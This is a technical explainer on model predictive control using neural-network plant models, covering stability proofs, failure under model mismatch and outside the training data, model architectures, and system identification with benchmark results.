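# Model predictive control with neural network models: identification, guarantees and failure outside the training data

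## What is model predictive control, and where does a neural network enter it?

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a physical system by planning repeatedly. A computer uses a mathematical model of the system to predict where different sequences of actions would lead over the next few seconds or hours. It picks the sequence predicted to best meet the control objective, carries out only the first action, then measures the system and plans again. Control engineers call the physical system, such as a chemical reactor, drone or robot arm, the plant. The plant's state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as temperatures, positions and speeds. Its input is the list of numbers the controller can set, such as valve openings or motor torques. The model is the function that predicts the plant's next state from its current state and input.

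Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, credits A. Propoi with first describing the method in 1963 and notes that others reinvented it several times that decade, with little effect because computers were too slow. Chemical process engineers adopted it successfully in the 1970s, since their plants change slowly enough for a computer to finish planning between measurements. Their controllers mostly used linear models, and nonlinear models drew wide attention only in the 1990s. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, list robotics, energy systems and autonomous driving among the method's current uses.

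Engineers have usually derived the model from physics or fitted a simple formula to measurements. They can instead use a deep neural network, a function with many layers of adjustable weights that a training procedure tunes until the function reproduces recorded data. Such a network can represent friction, airflow or reaction rates for which no usable equation exists. But the classical guarantees of MPC assume an exact model, and a trained network is never exact.

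### The loop and the optimisation problem

At each sampling instant the controller goes through the same steps:

1. Measure the plant's current state, x. (Where sensors do not capture the whole state, a separate estimator has to reconstruct it.)
2. Use the model to predict the states that a candidate sequence of inputs would produce over the next N steps. The number N is the horizon.
3. Find the sequence with the lowest total cost among those that keep all predicted states and inputs within their limits.
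4. Apply the first input of that sequence to the plant and discard the rest.
5. Wait for the next sampling instant and return to step 1.

Throwing away most of each plan lets the controller react to disturbances. If a gust pushes a drone sideways, the next plan starts from where the drone actually is.

Written in full, the problem in step 3 is to choose inputs u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) that minimise

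J = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

subject to four conditions:

- x(0) = x: the prediction starts at the measured state.
- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) for k = 0, …, N−1: each predicted state follows from the one before through the model f.
- x(k) lies in X and u(k) lies in U for k = 0, …, N−1: X is the set of permitted states and U the set of permitted inputs.
- x(N) lies in T: the prediction must end in the terminal set T, a region inside X from which a known controller can keep the plant safe.

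The stage cost ℓ penalises distance from the target and, usually, control effort. A common choice is the quadratic form xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R weight the two terms. The terminal cost F represents the cost incurred after the horizon. V(x) is the lowest value of J attainable from the state x.

A longer horizon makes the choice of F matter less but takes more computation, so the available computing power usually determines N. For some states, no sequence satisfies all the conditions, so the problem is infeasible and the solver has no input to return. For this reason, many practical controllers penalise violations of the state limits instead of forbidding them, as Reiter and colleagues note.

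### A worked example

A simple example is the model f(x, u) = 2x + u, whose state x is a single number. With zero input, the state doubles at every step. The target state is zero, the input must stay between −1 and 1, the stage cost is x² + u², and the horizon is two steps. The terminal set is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, and the terminal cost is 5x². The measured state is 0.8.

The predicted states are x(1) = 1.6 + u(0) and x(2) = 2x(1) + u(1). It is easiest to work backwards. For a given x(1), the second input affects only the terms u(1)² + 5(2x(1) + u(1))². Setting the derivative to zero gives u(1) = −(5/3)x(1), and these terms then add up to (10/3)x(1)². With the stage cost x(1)² included, everything after the first step costs (13/3)x(1)². The first input should therefore minimise

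u(0)² + (13/3)(1.6 + u(0))².

Without a limit on the input, the best u(0) would be −1.3. Because the cost is a convex quadratic in u(0), the best permitted value is the one nearest to −1.3, which is −1. That gives x(1) = 0.6, u(1) = −1 and x(2) = 0.2, which satisfies every condition. The total cost is 0.64 + 1 + 0.36 + 1 + 0.2 = 3.2, and the controller applies u(0) = −1.

If the plant behaves exactly as predicted, the next measured state is 0.6. The old plan's next input was also −1, but solving the problem again from 0.6 gives −0.975, because the two-step window now extends one step further.

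### Why the loop is stable when the model is exact

Planning over a finite horizon carries a risk: a sequence that looks cheap for N steps may lead to a state from which every continuation breaks a limit. The terminal set and terminal cost remove that risk, provided the designer can find a simple controller κ with the following properties for every x in T. Its input κ(x) is permitted, the next state f(x, κ(x)) is again in T, and

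F(f(x, κ(x))) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, κ(x)).

The inequality requires the terminal cost to fall by at least the stage cost at each step under κ. In the example, κ(x) = −2x satisfies the inequality. It brings the state to zero in one step and respects the input limit as long as x is between −0.5 and 0.5. The stage cost of that step is x² + 4x² = 5x². T and F were chosen to match this interval and this cost.

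Suppose the problem has a solution at the current state x, with inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) and predicted states ending at x(N) in T. The controller applies u(0) and, because the model is exact, the plant arrives at x(1). Dropping the used input and appending the simple controller's gives a plan for the next instant, u(1), …, u(N−1), κ(x(N)). This plan is valid because the previous optimisation has already checked the states up to x(N), and the added step stays inside T. So the problem has a solution at the next instant too and, by the same argument, at every later one, a property called recursive feasibility.

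The same shifted plan proves stability. Compared with the old plan it saves the stage cost already paid, ℓ(x, u(0)), and the old terminal cost F(x(N)). It adds the stage cost of the appended step and a new terminal cost, which by the inequality above together come to no more than F(x(N)). Its total is therefore at most V(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)). The optimiser may find something better but cannot do worse, so

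V(x(1)) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)).

V is never negative, and it falls at every step unless the plant is at its target. Because V can't fall below zero, the decreases must shrink towards zero, so the state must approach the target. A function that proves stability in this way is called a Lyapunov function, and it is usually compared to the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest. The full proof also needs upper and lower bounds on V in terms of the distance to the target, which ensure that a plant starting close to the target stays close.

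This holds in the example. The first step contributes 0.64 + 1 = 1.64 to V, so V should fall from 3.2 to 1.56 or less. The shifted plan, with inputs −1 and −0.4, gives exactly 1.56, and the new optimum is 1.53.

Some controllers use no terminal set or terminal cost. Grüne shows that V can still fall at each step by a fixed fraction of the stage cost if the horizon is long enough and V satisfies suitable bounds.

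### What breaks when the model is wrong

The argument fails at the step "the plant arrives at x(1)". Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, write the plant as a separate function g, which may be unknown. The controller optimises its inputs on f but applies them to g, so the next state is g(x, u(0)) rather than f(x, u(0)). The shifted plan then starts from a state that no earlier optimisation has checked, and it may cross a limit, miss the terminal set or have a higher cost than the plan it replaces. Schimperna, Bold and colleagues (2025) state in *Stability of data-driven Koopman MPC with terminal conditions* that neither recursive feasibility nor stability is then guaranteed. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) calls the assumption of a perfect model "very strong and not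 acceptable" in most cases.

How much damage an error does depends on its size and on what the model does with it afterwards. The one-step error is the difference between the plant's true next state and the model's prediction from the same state and input, g(x, u) − f(x, u). The Lipschitz constant of a function bounds how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. For the model's dependence on the state, it is a number L such that

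|f(x, u) − f(y, u)| ≤ L|x − y|

for all states x and y and every permitted input u. If the one-step error never exceeds η, then, as Schimperna and colleagues show, the shifted plan's predicted state after i steps lies within Lⁱη of the corresponding state in the old plan. With L below 1 the discrepancy fades along the horizon, while with L above 1 the bound grows geometrically.

The example has L = 2. Suppose the real plant is 2.4x + u, so that the model's growth factor is too low. From 0.8, the input −1 takes the plant to 0.92 instead of the predicted 0.6, a one-step error of 0.32. Continuing the old plan from 0.92 gives predicted states of 0.84 and then 1.28, where the old predictions were 0.2 and 0. The gap doubles at each step, from 0.32 to 0.64 to 1.28. No other permitted plan reaches the terminal set, since even two inputs of −1 bring the predicted state down only to 0.68. The controller's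 optimization problem therefore has no solution after a single step. The real plant was already uncontrollable at 0.8, because even the strongest permitted input could not stop the state from growing, but the predicted 0.6 would have given a designer no warning of this.

A smaller error does less harm. If the plant is 2.2x + u, the state moves from 0.8 to 0.76 and V falls only to about 2.75, not to the predicted 1.56, but the loop still reaches zero. MPC thus has some built-in tolerance for model error. Researchers who prove theorems about learned models try to quantify that tolerance, for instance through input-to-state stability (a bound on the final distance from the target in terms of the size of the disturbances), or to enlarge it by having the controller plan against stricter limits than the real ones.

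All of this depends on knowing η, which for a learned model applies only within a particular region. The training distribution is the spread of states and inputs from which the model's training data came. Moldenhauer and colleagues define the mismatch between f and g only on a set of states where a bound is known. For a model learned from data, that set must contain enough data. Their definition also takes the worst case over all permitted inputs, so the data must cover the inputs as well as the states. A drone model trained on careful flights, for example, would have data for a gentle hover but not for full thrust applied from that hover.

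A Lipschitz constant does not fill this gap. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that every ordinary feedforward network with Lipschitz activation functions has such a constant. For common activations, it is at most the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. But the constant limits only how quickly the predictions change with the input. A model that predicts the same next state for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero and may be wrong everywhere.

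### Three places for a network

The most direct option is to use the network as the whole model. It predicts the next state from a state and an input, while the control loop, cost function and constraints stay the same. The optimiser then has to work with a complicated nonlinear function, and every prediction depends on the training data.

A network can also correct a physical model. Schoellig and colleagues write the prediction as the sum of a part from prior knowledge and a learned part, and train the learned part on what the physical part doesn't explain. For a drone, the first part might come from the equations of rigid-body motion, while the network predicts the aerodynamic forces they omit. Far from the training data, the physical part is still informative, though the network may add an arbitrary error. Setting the physical part to zero gives the all-network model.

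Third, the network can be the controller itself. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025), whose application is type-1 diabetes, starts from the observation that MPC is a fixed function from the measured state to the first control input. A network can learn this function from solved examples and then run without online optimisation, which is known as approximate MPC. The network's errors then directly affect the control input, in addition to any error in the model that produced the examples.

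Some "data-driven" MPC methods use recorded trajectories directly in place of a neural network or other model. They rely on a result for linear systems known as Willems' lemma. The recordings must be varied enough to satisfy a rank condition, and noise in them causes prediction errors.

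## Which kinds of neural network serve as the model?

The networks used as the model f differ mainly in what the state x contains. Most also predict the sensor readings y(k) from that state. The controller can predict directly from the latest readings if the state contains measured quantities, but if it contains numbers internal to the network, the controller also needs an observer, an algorithm that estimates them from past inputs and measurements.

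Feedforward networks, which pass data once from input to output and keep no memory, came first. Control engineers were using them as predictors by the early 1990s, and their use spread through academia and industry. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* reports a current consensus that they represent long-term behaviour poorly. Recurrent networks, which carry a state from one step to the next, address this weakness, and the most capable of them appeared in MPC studies from the late 2010s. Meanwhile, robotics researchers began to plan with models learned from camera images. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cites planners of this kind from 2015 onwards. Some of these models predict future pixels, while others, including the newest, predict a compressed description of the image.

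### Feedforward one-step models

With one hidden layer, a feedforward model has the form

x(k+1) = W₂ φ(W₁ v(k) + b₁) + b₂,

where v(k) stacks the state x(k) and the input u(k) into one vector. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ hold the trainable weights, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as tanh, that acts on each entry. A deeper network repeats the inner step.

Designers often have the network output the change in the state instead:

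x(k+1) = x(k) + τ f_θ(x(k), u(k)),

where τ is the sampling time and θ stands for all the weights. Over a short interval the state changes little, so even a network whose outputs are close to zero gives a passable prediction.

The model's state here is the plant's own state, so the controller needs no observer as long as sensors measure all of it. The network's flexibility makes the optimisation harder. Each step of the horizon adds a nonlinear equation that requires one pass through the network and its derivatives. The planning problem is also generally no longer convex, so a solver may return a plan that is only locally optimal.

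### NARX models: a window of past data

Many plants do not reveal their whole state. One reading of a pendulum's angle cannot show which way it is swinging, but two successive readings can. A neural NARX model (nonlinear autoregressive with exogenous inputs) uses this fact. It is a feedforward network η that predicts the next measurement from a window of M past steps:

y(k+1) = η(y(k), …, y(k−M+1), u(k), …, u(k−M)).

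The state consists of the last M measurements and the M inputs before the current one. At each step the oldest pair drops out, the remaining entries shift by one place, and the newest pair enters, so the network predicts only the new measurement. The controller stores all these values, so it needs no observer.

The window makes the state large. With 12 measurements and six inputs, five steps already give 90 numbers. Sensor noise also enters the state unfiltered, and the model cannot account for any influence that is older than the window and has left no trace in the readings since.

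### Echo state, LSTM and GRU networks

Other recurrent networks replace the window with an internal state. An echo state network has the form

x(k+1) = σ(U x(k) + V y(k) + W u(k)),

where the sigmoid function σ squashes each entry into the range from 0 to 1. The predicted output is a weighted sum of this state and the previous input:

y(k) = P x(k) + D u(k−1).

The designer draws U, V and W at random, with U sparse and all its eigenvalues inside the unit circle, and trains only P and D. The output depends linearly on P and D, so ordinary least squares finds their best values. The method works only if the random part produces responses whose weighted sum can approximate the plant's behavior.

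In a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, training adjusts every weight. The state consists of two vectors, c and h:

c(k+1) = r(k)∘c(k) + i(k)∘tanh(W u(k) + U h(k) + b)

h(k+1) = o(k)∘tanh(c(k+1)),

and the predicted output is a linear function of h. The symbol ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. The vectors r, i and o are gates: each is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of u(k) and h(k), with its own weights, so its entries lie between 0 and 1. Where r is close to 1 and i close to 0, an entry of c passes on almost unchanged, and the network can retain information over many steps, such as how much heat a reactor's walls have absorbed. The gates also ease training. In a recurrent network without them, the calculated effect of an early input on a late output tends to vanish or explode, which leaves the training procedure with little to work from.

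The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler version with a single state vector:

x(k+1) = r(k)∘x(k) + (1 − r(k))∘tanh(W u(k) + U(s(k)∘x(k)) + b),

where r and s are gates. With n units it has n state numbers and three sets of weights, while an LSTM has 2n and four.

The internal state of these networks generally has no physical meaning, so no sensor can measure it. A designer who wants to limit a temperature has to constrain the predicted output, since no entry of the state corresponds to temperature. The usual observer, which estimates the state, is a copy of the network that runs alongside the plant and is corrected using the difference between measured and predicted output. In some networks, any two copies with the same inputs converge to each other (a consequence of incremental input-to-state stability, or δISS), so the effect of a wrong starting state fades even without correction.

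### Neural differential equations

The models above predict from one sampling instant to the next. A neural ordinary differential equation instead gives the state's rate of change, dx/dt = f_θ(x, u), which a numerical solver integrates over the interval. One step of the simplest solver, Euler's method, reproduces the increment model above. More accurate solvers evaluate the network more often. The classical Runge–Kutta method evaluates it four times per step, so a 20-step prediction takes 80 evaluations. A continuous-time model lets the designer change the sampling time without retraining and include known physical equations in their original form. The state usually consists of physical quantities, which sensors must measure or an observer must estimate.

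*Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes universal differential equations, which keep the known terms and use a neural network only for the unknown ones. In its ecosystem example, each species' own growth follows a known formula, while networks learn how species affect one another.

Port-Hamiltonian networks build in an energy balance. They have the form

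dx/dt = (J(x) − R(x))∇H(x) + G(x)u, y = G(x)ᵀ∇H(x),

where networks represent the stored energy H and the matrices J, R and G. Setting J = S − Sᵀ and R = LLᵀ, with S and L as network outputs, makes J antisymmetric and R positive semidefinite whatever the weights. The J term then cancels out of the energy balance, leaving

dH/dt = yᵀu − ∇HᵀR∇H ≤ yᵀu.

The model can't gain energy faster than the input supplies it, even far from the training data. The learned energy function may still be wrong. Drgoňa and colleagues also note that the form alone does not make the plant's resting point stable in the model.

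### Physical models with learned corrections

In discrete time, the most common way to combine physics and learning is the residual model, which adds a network's correction to a physical prediction. Kübel, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-based Regularization for Learning Residual Dynamics in Neural MPC*, built one for an omnidirectional drone, whose four rotors tilt so that it can hold almost any orientation. Their physical model covers rigid-body motion, thrust and the lag of the tilting motors, but leaves out turbulent airflow, including the extra lift a rotor produces near the ground.

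Their network has one hidden layer of 32 nodes. From the height, velocity, orientation, tilt angles and rotor thrusts, it predicts a correction to the linear acceleration only. The team recorded 15 minutes of flight with the uncorrected controller. For each 0.1-second step, the training target a was the gap between measured and predicted velocity, divided by the length of the step. The loss for a network output a_θ was

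|a − a_θ|² + λ max(0, ΔE), with ΔE = ½m(|v₁|² − |v₀|²) + mg(h₁ − h₀).

Here v₁ and h₁ are the velocity and height predicted with the correction, v₀ and h₀ are those predicted without it, m is the mass, g is gravitational acceleration and λ is 1,000. The second term penalises any correction that raises the robot's predicted energy, which is meant to discourage corrections that make the controller's acceleration commands jumpy.

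In flight tests where the robot moved between two difficult poses and held them, the mean position error was 0.128 m with the physical model alone, 0.081 m with an ordinary residual network added, and 0.082 m with the version that includes the energy term. On a circular path, the errors were 0.159, 0.127 and 0.107 m respectively. The energy term therefore made almost no difference to accuracy in the first test but cut the error by about 15% in the second. It also made acceleration smoother during the transitions between poses. Kübel and colleagues report an average error over three scenarios of 0.112 m with the energy term and 0.147 m with the physical model alone, but they give separate figures for only two scenarios. If these are plain averages, the error in the third fell by only a few percent.

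The energy term also penalises corrections that add energy even when the real airflow adds it, as with extra lift near the ground. This bias arises because the term compares the corrected prediction with the physical model rather than the measured motion.

A network can also supply the uncertain parameters of a known physical equation, such as reaction rates that vary with temperature. A network's output layer can enforce a known constraint, such as a concentration lying between 0 and 1. Physics-informed training leaves the network's architecture unchanged and adds a penalty to the loss when predictions violate a known physical law.

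*On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* combines several of these ideas on a simulated chemical plant with two reactors and a separator. The physics-based model consists of three LSTMs, one per vessel, connected in the same way as the plant's pipes. Its concentrations can't leave the range from 0 to 1, and the loss penalises any pair of concentrations in a vessel that adds up to more than 1. The comparison model is an ordinary three-layer LSTM with the same number of units. The physics-based model scored 82.7 and the ordinary one 62.5, on a scale where 100 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The physics-based model predicted 11 of the 12 outputs better, all except the liquid level in the separator. The test used a single simulated sequence, and the models differed in three ways, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

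### Koopman models

Koopman models are an attempt to keep the planning problem convex even though the plant is nonlinear. An encoder ψ "lifts" the state x to a longer vector z = ψ(x), chosen so that z follows linear dynamics:

z(k+1) = A z(k) + B u(k), x(k) ≈ C z(k).

With a quadratic cost and linear limits, planning becomes a convex quadratic programme, which solvers handle quickly and to a global optimum. The encoder runs only once per sampling instant, before the optimisation starts, so a large encoder does not slow the solver. If sensors measure x, the controller needs no observer.

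The system dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁² is nonlinear because of the square. Lifting adds the square as a third state, z₃ = x₁². Since dz₃/dt = −2z₃, the vector (x₁, x₂, z₃) follows exactly linear dynamics. Most plants would need infinitely many extra states to become exactly linear. In a deep Koopman model, training finds a finite set that makes the dynamics approximately linear.

Inputs complicate this. If the first equation becomes dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u, the third becomes dz₃/dt = −2z₃ + 2x₁u. The product of state and input has no place in a linear model. A bilinear model adds it:

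z(k+1) = (A + u₁(k)G₁ + … + uₘ(k)Gₘ) z(k) + B u(k),

where m is the number of inputs and each Gᵢ is a learned matrix.

Pagi and Sorek (2026), in *Bilinear Mamba-Koopman Neural MPC for Varying Dynamics*, add such terms to an earlier model called MamKO. MamKO takes its design from Mamba, a network architecture for sequences, and generates the matrices A and B afresh from recent measurements and inputs, so that it can follow a plant that changes over time. It keeps A independent of the planned input in order to preserve convexity. The bilinear version gives this up, and its controller has to linearise the model around the current plan, solve a convex problem and repeat. Pagi and Sorek compared the two on simulated plants, with these results for the bilinear model relative to the linear one:

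| Simulated plant | Forecast error | Control cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | about 29% lower | 6% higher |
| The same, with varying friction | 3–5% lower | 3% lower |
| Two reactors and a separator | equal | 19% lower |
| The same, with a decaying catalyst | equal | 30% lower |

Better forecasts did not go with better control. The largest improvement in forecasting came with slightly worse control, and forecasting did not improve where control improved most. (The last forecast entry uses errors averaged over the final 50 passes through the training data. Measured at each model's best pass, the bilinear model's error was 23% higher.) The 30% gain depended on linearising and solving five times per control step. When this was done only once per step, the bilinear controller did slightly worse than the linear one.

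Five rounds took 0.88 seconds per control step on the reactor plant, compared with 0.10 seconds for the linear model. That is fast enough for reactors sampled every 18 seconds, but both controllers were too slow for the cart, which needs a new input every 20 milliseconds. The evidence is also limited because each control result comes from ten simulated runs and the linear baseline is Pagi and Sorek's own retrained copy of MamKO. On the cart with varying friction, the copy's forecast error was about 18 times that published for the original.

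### Latent world models

Robots often have no sensor for the quantities that matter to a task, such as the position of a block or the shape of a rope, but a camera image shows them. A latent world model predicts the future of such images in a compressed, or latent, space. It has two parts:

z(k) = enc(o(k)), z(k+1) ≈ pred(z(k), u(k)).

The encoder turns the image o(k) into a list of numbers z(k), and the predictor computes the next list from the current one and the action. The user states the goal as an image o_goal of the desired outcome. The controller then searches for the actions that minimise the distance between the last predicted state and the goal's encoding,

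|z(N) − enc(o_goal)|².

In the MPC problem, this is a terminal cost with no stage cost. The encoder replaces an observer, since it computes the state from the current image. But one image doesn't show how fast things are moving, so the predictors usually take several past frames.

DINO-WM uses DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of images, as its encoder and leaves it unchanged. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and describes each by a vector. The predictor is a transformer, a network that relates the elements of a sequence to one another, and is trained on recorded trajectories without rewards or task labels. On Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a block into a target position, DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of 50 trials with patch vectors, but the rate fell to 44% with a single vector for the whole image. In a harder version with block shapes absent from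 the training data, the success rate with patch vectors was only 34%.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same idea to real robot arms with its model V-JEPA 2-AC. The model's encoder, which has about a billion weights, is pretrained on video and then frozen. A predictor with about 300 million weights then learns from under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and the arm's recorded positions. The researchers ran the model without further training on arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. In three reaching tests, the gripper came within 4 cm of its goal. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the user had to supply intermediate goal images as well as the final one. The planner could move the gripper at most about 13 cm per action, because larger movements were relatively unlike those in the training data.

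V-JEPA 2-AC describes each frame with about 360,000 numbers, while *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses 192. LeWorldModel has 15 million weights, and its encoder and predictor train together from raw images. This risks collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same description, making prediction trivially perfect and the model useless. To prevent this, the loss includes a term that pushes the descriptions towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

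LeWorldModel's small state makes planning up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, and each plan takes under one second. LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM on Push-T and a simulated reaching task. It did slightly worse on a 3D cube task and worse on the simplest task, moving a point between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple scene cannot fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian, and that forcing it to do so distorts the model's description of the scene.

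All three models plan with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and resamples around them. Each sequence needs its own rollout, a multi-step prediction in which each output of the predictor becomes its next input. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) points out that CEM scales poorly as the number of action variables grows. Safety limits are also harder to express for these models than for the other families. A rule such as "stay 5 cm from the wall" is a simple inequality in physical coordinates but has no known formula in latent coordinates.

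### What structure buys and what it assumes

A network with built-in structure has less to learn from data. In the chemical plant, matching the network's connections to the pipes rules out any direct influence between unconnected vessels before training begins. Latent world models have almost no such structure and depend instead on the coverage of their training data. Zhou and colleagues and Maes and colleagues both list sufficiently varied recordings among their models' requirements.

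A model's structure also affects its predictions where there are no data. Schoellig and colleagues give the example of a car on terrain whose height follows a cosine curve. The height measurements are noisy and have a gap. A regression built from periodic functions of the right form predicts the height correctly across the gap. But the same kind of regression with unsuitable functions can be wrong and overconfident, and measurements from outside the gap may not be enough to detect the mistake.

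A model structure can reduce accuracy when its assumptions are false. A linear Koopman model cannot represent products of state and input. A network constrained to be stable is a poor model of a plant with an unstable equilibrium, such as a pendulum balanced upright. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* advises checking that the plant's recorded trajectories look stable before imposing the constraint.

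## How is the model trained and tested, and how do its errors grow?

Designers fit the model's weights to data recorded from the plant, whatever structure they choose. Control engineers call the whole procedure, from planning the experiment to checking the fitted model, system identification.

### Collecting the data

A recording is informative only if the inputs vary enough to show how the plant responds. Engineers call varying the inputs in this way exciting the plant. If a tank sits at one level with its valve half open, even a million samples contain no information about how it responds at other valve positions.

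For a linear model, the requirement on the training data can be stated exactly. Write the model as x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) and collect the recorded states and inputs in a matrix M, with one column per sample. As Schoellig and colleagues note, least squares gives A and B in closed form if MMᵀ is invertible. It is not invertible when the same linear relation between states and inputs holds in every sample, which can happen when an existing controller generates the data. For example, if the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) runs under the controller u = −1.5x, every recorded step satisfies x(k+1) = 0.5x(k). The correct model fits these data perfectly, but so do 0.5x + 0u, in which the input has no effect, and 3.5x + 2u. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these models, but adding a small random signal to the input makes it possible, because the input is then no longer a fixed multiple of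 the state.

Schoukens (2018), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, contrasts the flat plane of a linear model with the curved surface of a nonlinear one. Data determine the shape of the curved surface only in the region they sample, and Schoukens advises against extrapolating beyond it. The experiment must therefore cover the states and inputs that the controller will later use.

*Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (Busetto, Cereda and colleagues, 2025) provides about 75,000 samples from a 45-gram quadrotor. The drone is unstable without feedback, so the team flew it under a feedback controller and varied the paths it followed. One path traces squares at two heights, another joins 52 random points, and a third moves the drone back and forth along all three axes at frequencies that rise from 0.1 to 0.5 Hz. A fourth path, a slowly rotating ellipse, is used only for testing.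 The team kept the drone's commanded heading fixed throughout, so even these varied flights contain little information about turning.

Logs from routine operation usually cover far less, because a working controller holds the plant near its target and responds to a given state in much the same way each time. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for a robot arm on recordings of the arm under an existing control policy. To widen the range of actions, they added "play data", recordings that need not follow that policy or complete any task.

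Even a careful experiment leaves gaps in the data, because experimenters avoid conditions that could crash a drone or overheat a reactor. But the most profitable operating point of a plant often lies at a temperature or pressure limit, so an MPC controller may run the plant where there is the least data.

### One-step and multi-step losses

The simplest training loss is the average of

|x(j+1) − f(x(j), u(j))|²

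over all recorded steps j. Each prediction starts from a recorded state, so the training procedure can treat the samples separately and in any order. A multi-step loss instead starts from x(j), feeds the model's predictions back into it for H steps, and adds up the errors:

|x(j+1) − x̂(j+1)|² + … + |x(j+H) − x̂(j+H)|²,

where x̂ is the predicted state. This penalises errors that build up, but the training procedure must differentiate through H successive uses of the network. Crosby and colleagues start with one step and gradually lengthen the rollouts to 16, so that the model learns accurate local predictions before it has to cope with its own errors.

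Another reason LSTMs and GRUs need multi-step training is that the recordings do not contain their internal state. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification*, cut their drone data into windows of 100 steps. A small extra network estimates the internal state at the start of each window from the 20 samples before it, and the loss covers the whole window. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* describes training on simulation error even for NARX models, whose state consists of recorded values.

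A third option is a direct multi-step predictor, which does not feed its predictions back into the model. It has a separate output for each future step and computes them all from the current state and the planned inputs. *Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) shows that this removes the error that accumulates when a one-step model is applied repeatedly. It needs more data, however, because each recorded trajectory then supplies only one training sample.

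Which option predicts best depends on whether the model's state is complete. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses all three for stable linear plants. If sensors measure the whole state, the avoidable part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n samples in every case. It is smallest for the one-step loss, larger for a one-step model with a multi-step loss, and largest for the direct predictor. A multi-step loss does worse than the one-step loss because it includes random disturbances accumulated over several steps instead of one. The direct predictor also has more coefficients to estimate as the horizon grows.

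If the sensors miss part of the state and the model treats their readings as complete, predicting many steps ahead directly becomes more accurate than repeating a one-step prediction. In one of their examples, the plant has two state variables. Each fades by a factor of 0.9 per step when left alone, and the second feeds into the first. A noisy sensor reads only the first. The best one-step prediction multiplies the reading by 0.989, so repeating it 20 times leaves 80% of the reading. The best direct prediction 20 steps ahead, calculated from the same matrices, keeps only 37%. The unmeasured variable sustains the reading for a while and then decays, which a model of the reading alone cannot represent.

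Somalwar and colleagues found the same two orderings in simulations of one small nonlinear system, though they used linear predictors rather than neural networks. The result suggests checking whether the model lacks state information, such as past readings, before attributing its errors to the loss.

### Testing in free simulation

The model can also be tested either one step at a time or in free simulation. In a one-step test, the model receives the true state before every prediction. In free simulation, it receives only the starting condition and the inputs, and makes each later prediction from its own earlier ones. MPC plans with rollouts of this kind, so the relevant test is free simulation over at least the full prediction horizon.

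One-step errors can look small because the system changes little between samples. On Busetto and colleagues' test path, the drone averages 1.44 m/s and the sensors record 100 samples per second, so a model that predicts no movement would be wrong by only about 1.4 cm per step. Busetto and colleagues include such a constant predictor as a baseline for this reason. Their main test simulates 50 steps, or half a second, from every possible instant of the test flights.

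The results below come from De Carli and colleagues, who tested their own network alongside the benchmark's reference models. Their network blends the gates of a GRU and an LSTM, and each unit learns its own mixture. The hybrid model combines physics with a neural network, and the two "residual" models are networks that predict changes in the drone's state.

| Model | Attitude error, 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | Position error, 50 steps |
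|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 0.06° | 1.2° | 14.6° | 12.7 cm |
| Hybrid | 0.15° | 2.2° | 13.2° | 11.2 cm |
| Residual feedforward | 0.13° | 1.9° | 13.0° | 17.1 cm |
| Residual LSTM | 0.38° | 2.1° | 13.3° | 25.7 cm |
| GRU–LSTM blend | 0.30° | 2.2° | 9.4° | 18.8 cm |

The physical model predicts attitude best one step ahead and worst 50 steps ahead. The blended network's attitude error is nearly five times the physical model's at one step, but clearly the lowest of all the models at 50. The blended network does not predict position best, probably because the physical and hybrid models calculate position by integrating velocity, while the black-box networks have to learn that relation from data.

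An older benchmark, the Wiener–Hammerstein circuit, passes a voltage through a filter, a component that saturates and a second filter. *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks* (Champneys, Beintema and colleagues, 2024) reports free-simulation tests of ten standard models on it. Linear models had a root-mean-square error of 43.4 mV and a GRU 3.97 mV. A small feedforward NARX network, fitted as an ordinary regression from past values to the next reading, had an error of 310 mV, about seven times that of the linear models. In 2026, De Carli and colleagues' blended network had an error of 3.50 mV with six units, compared with 32 in the earlier GRU. Champneys and colleagues list a much lower error, 0.241 mV, for a 2021 state-space network that estimates its starting state with an encoder.

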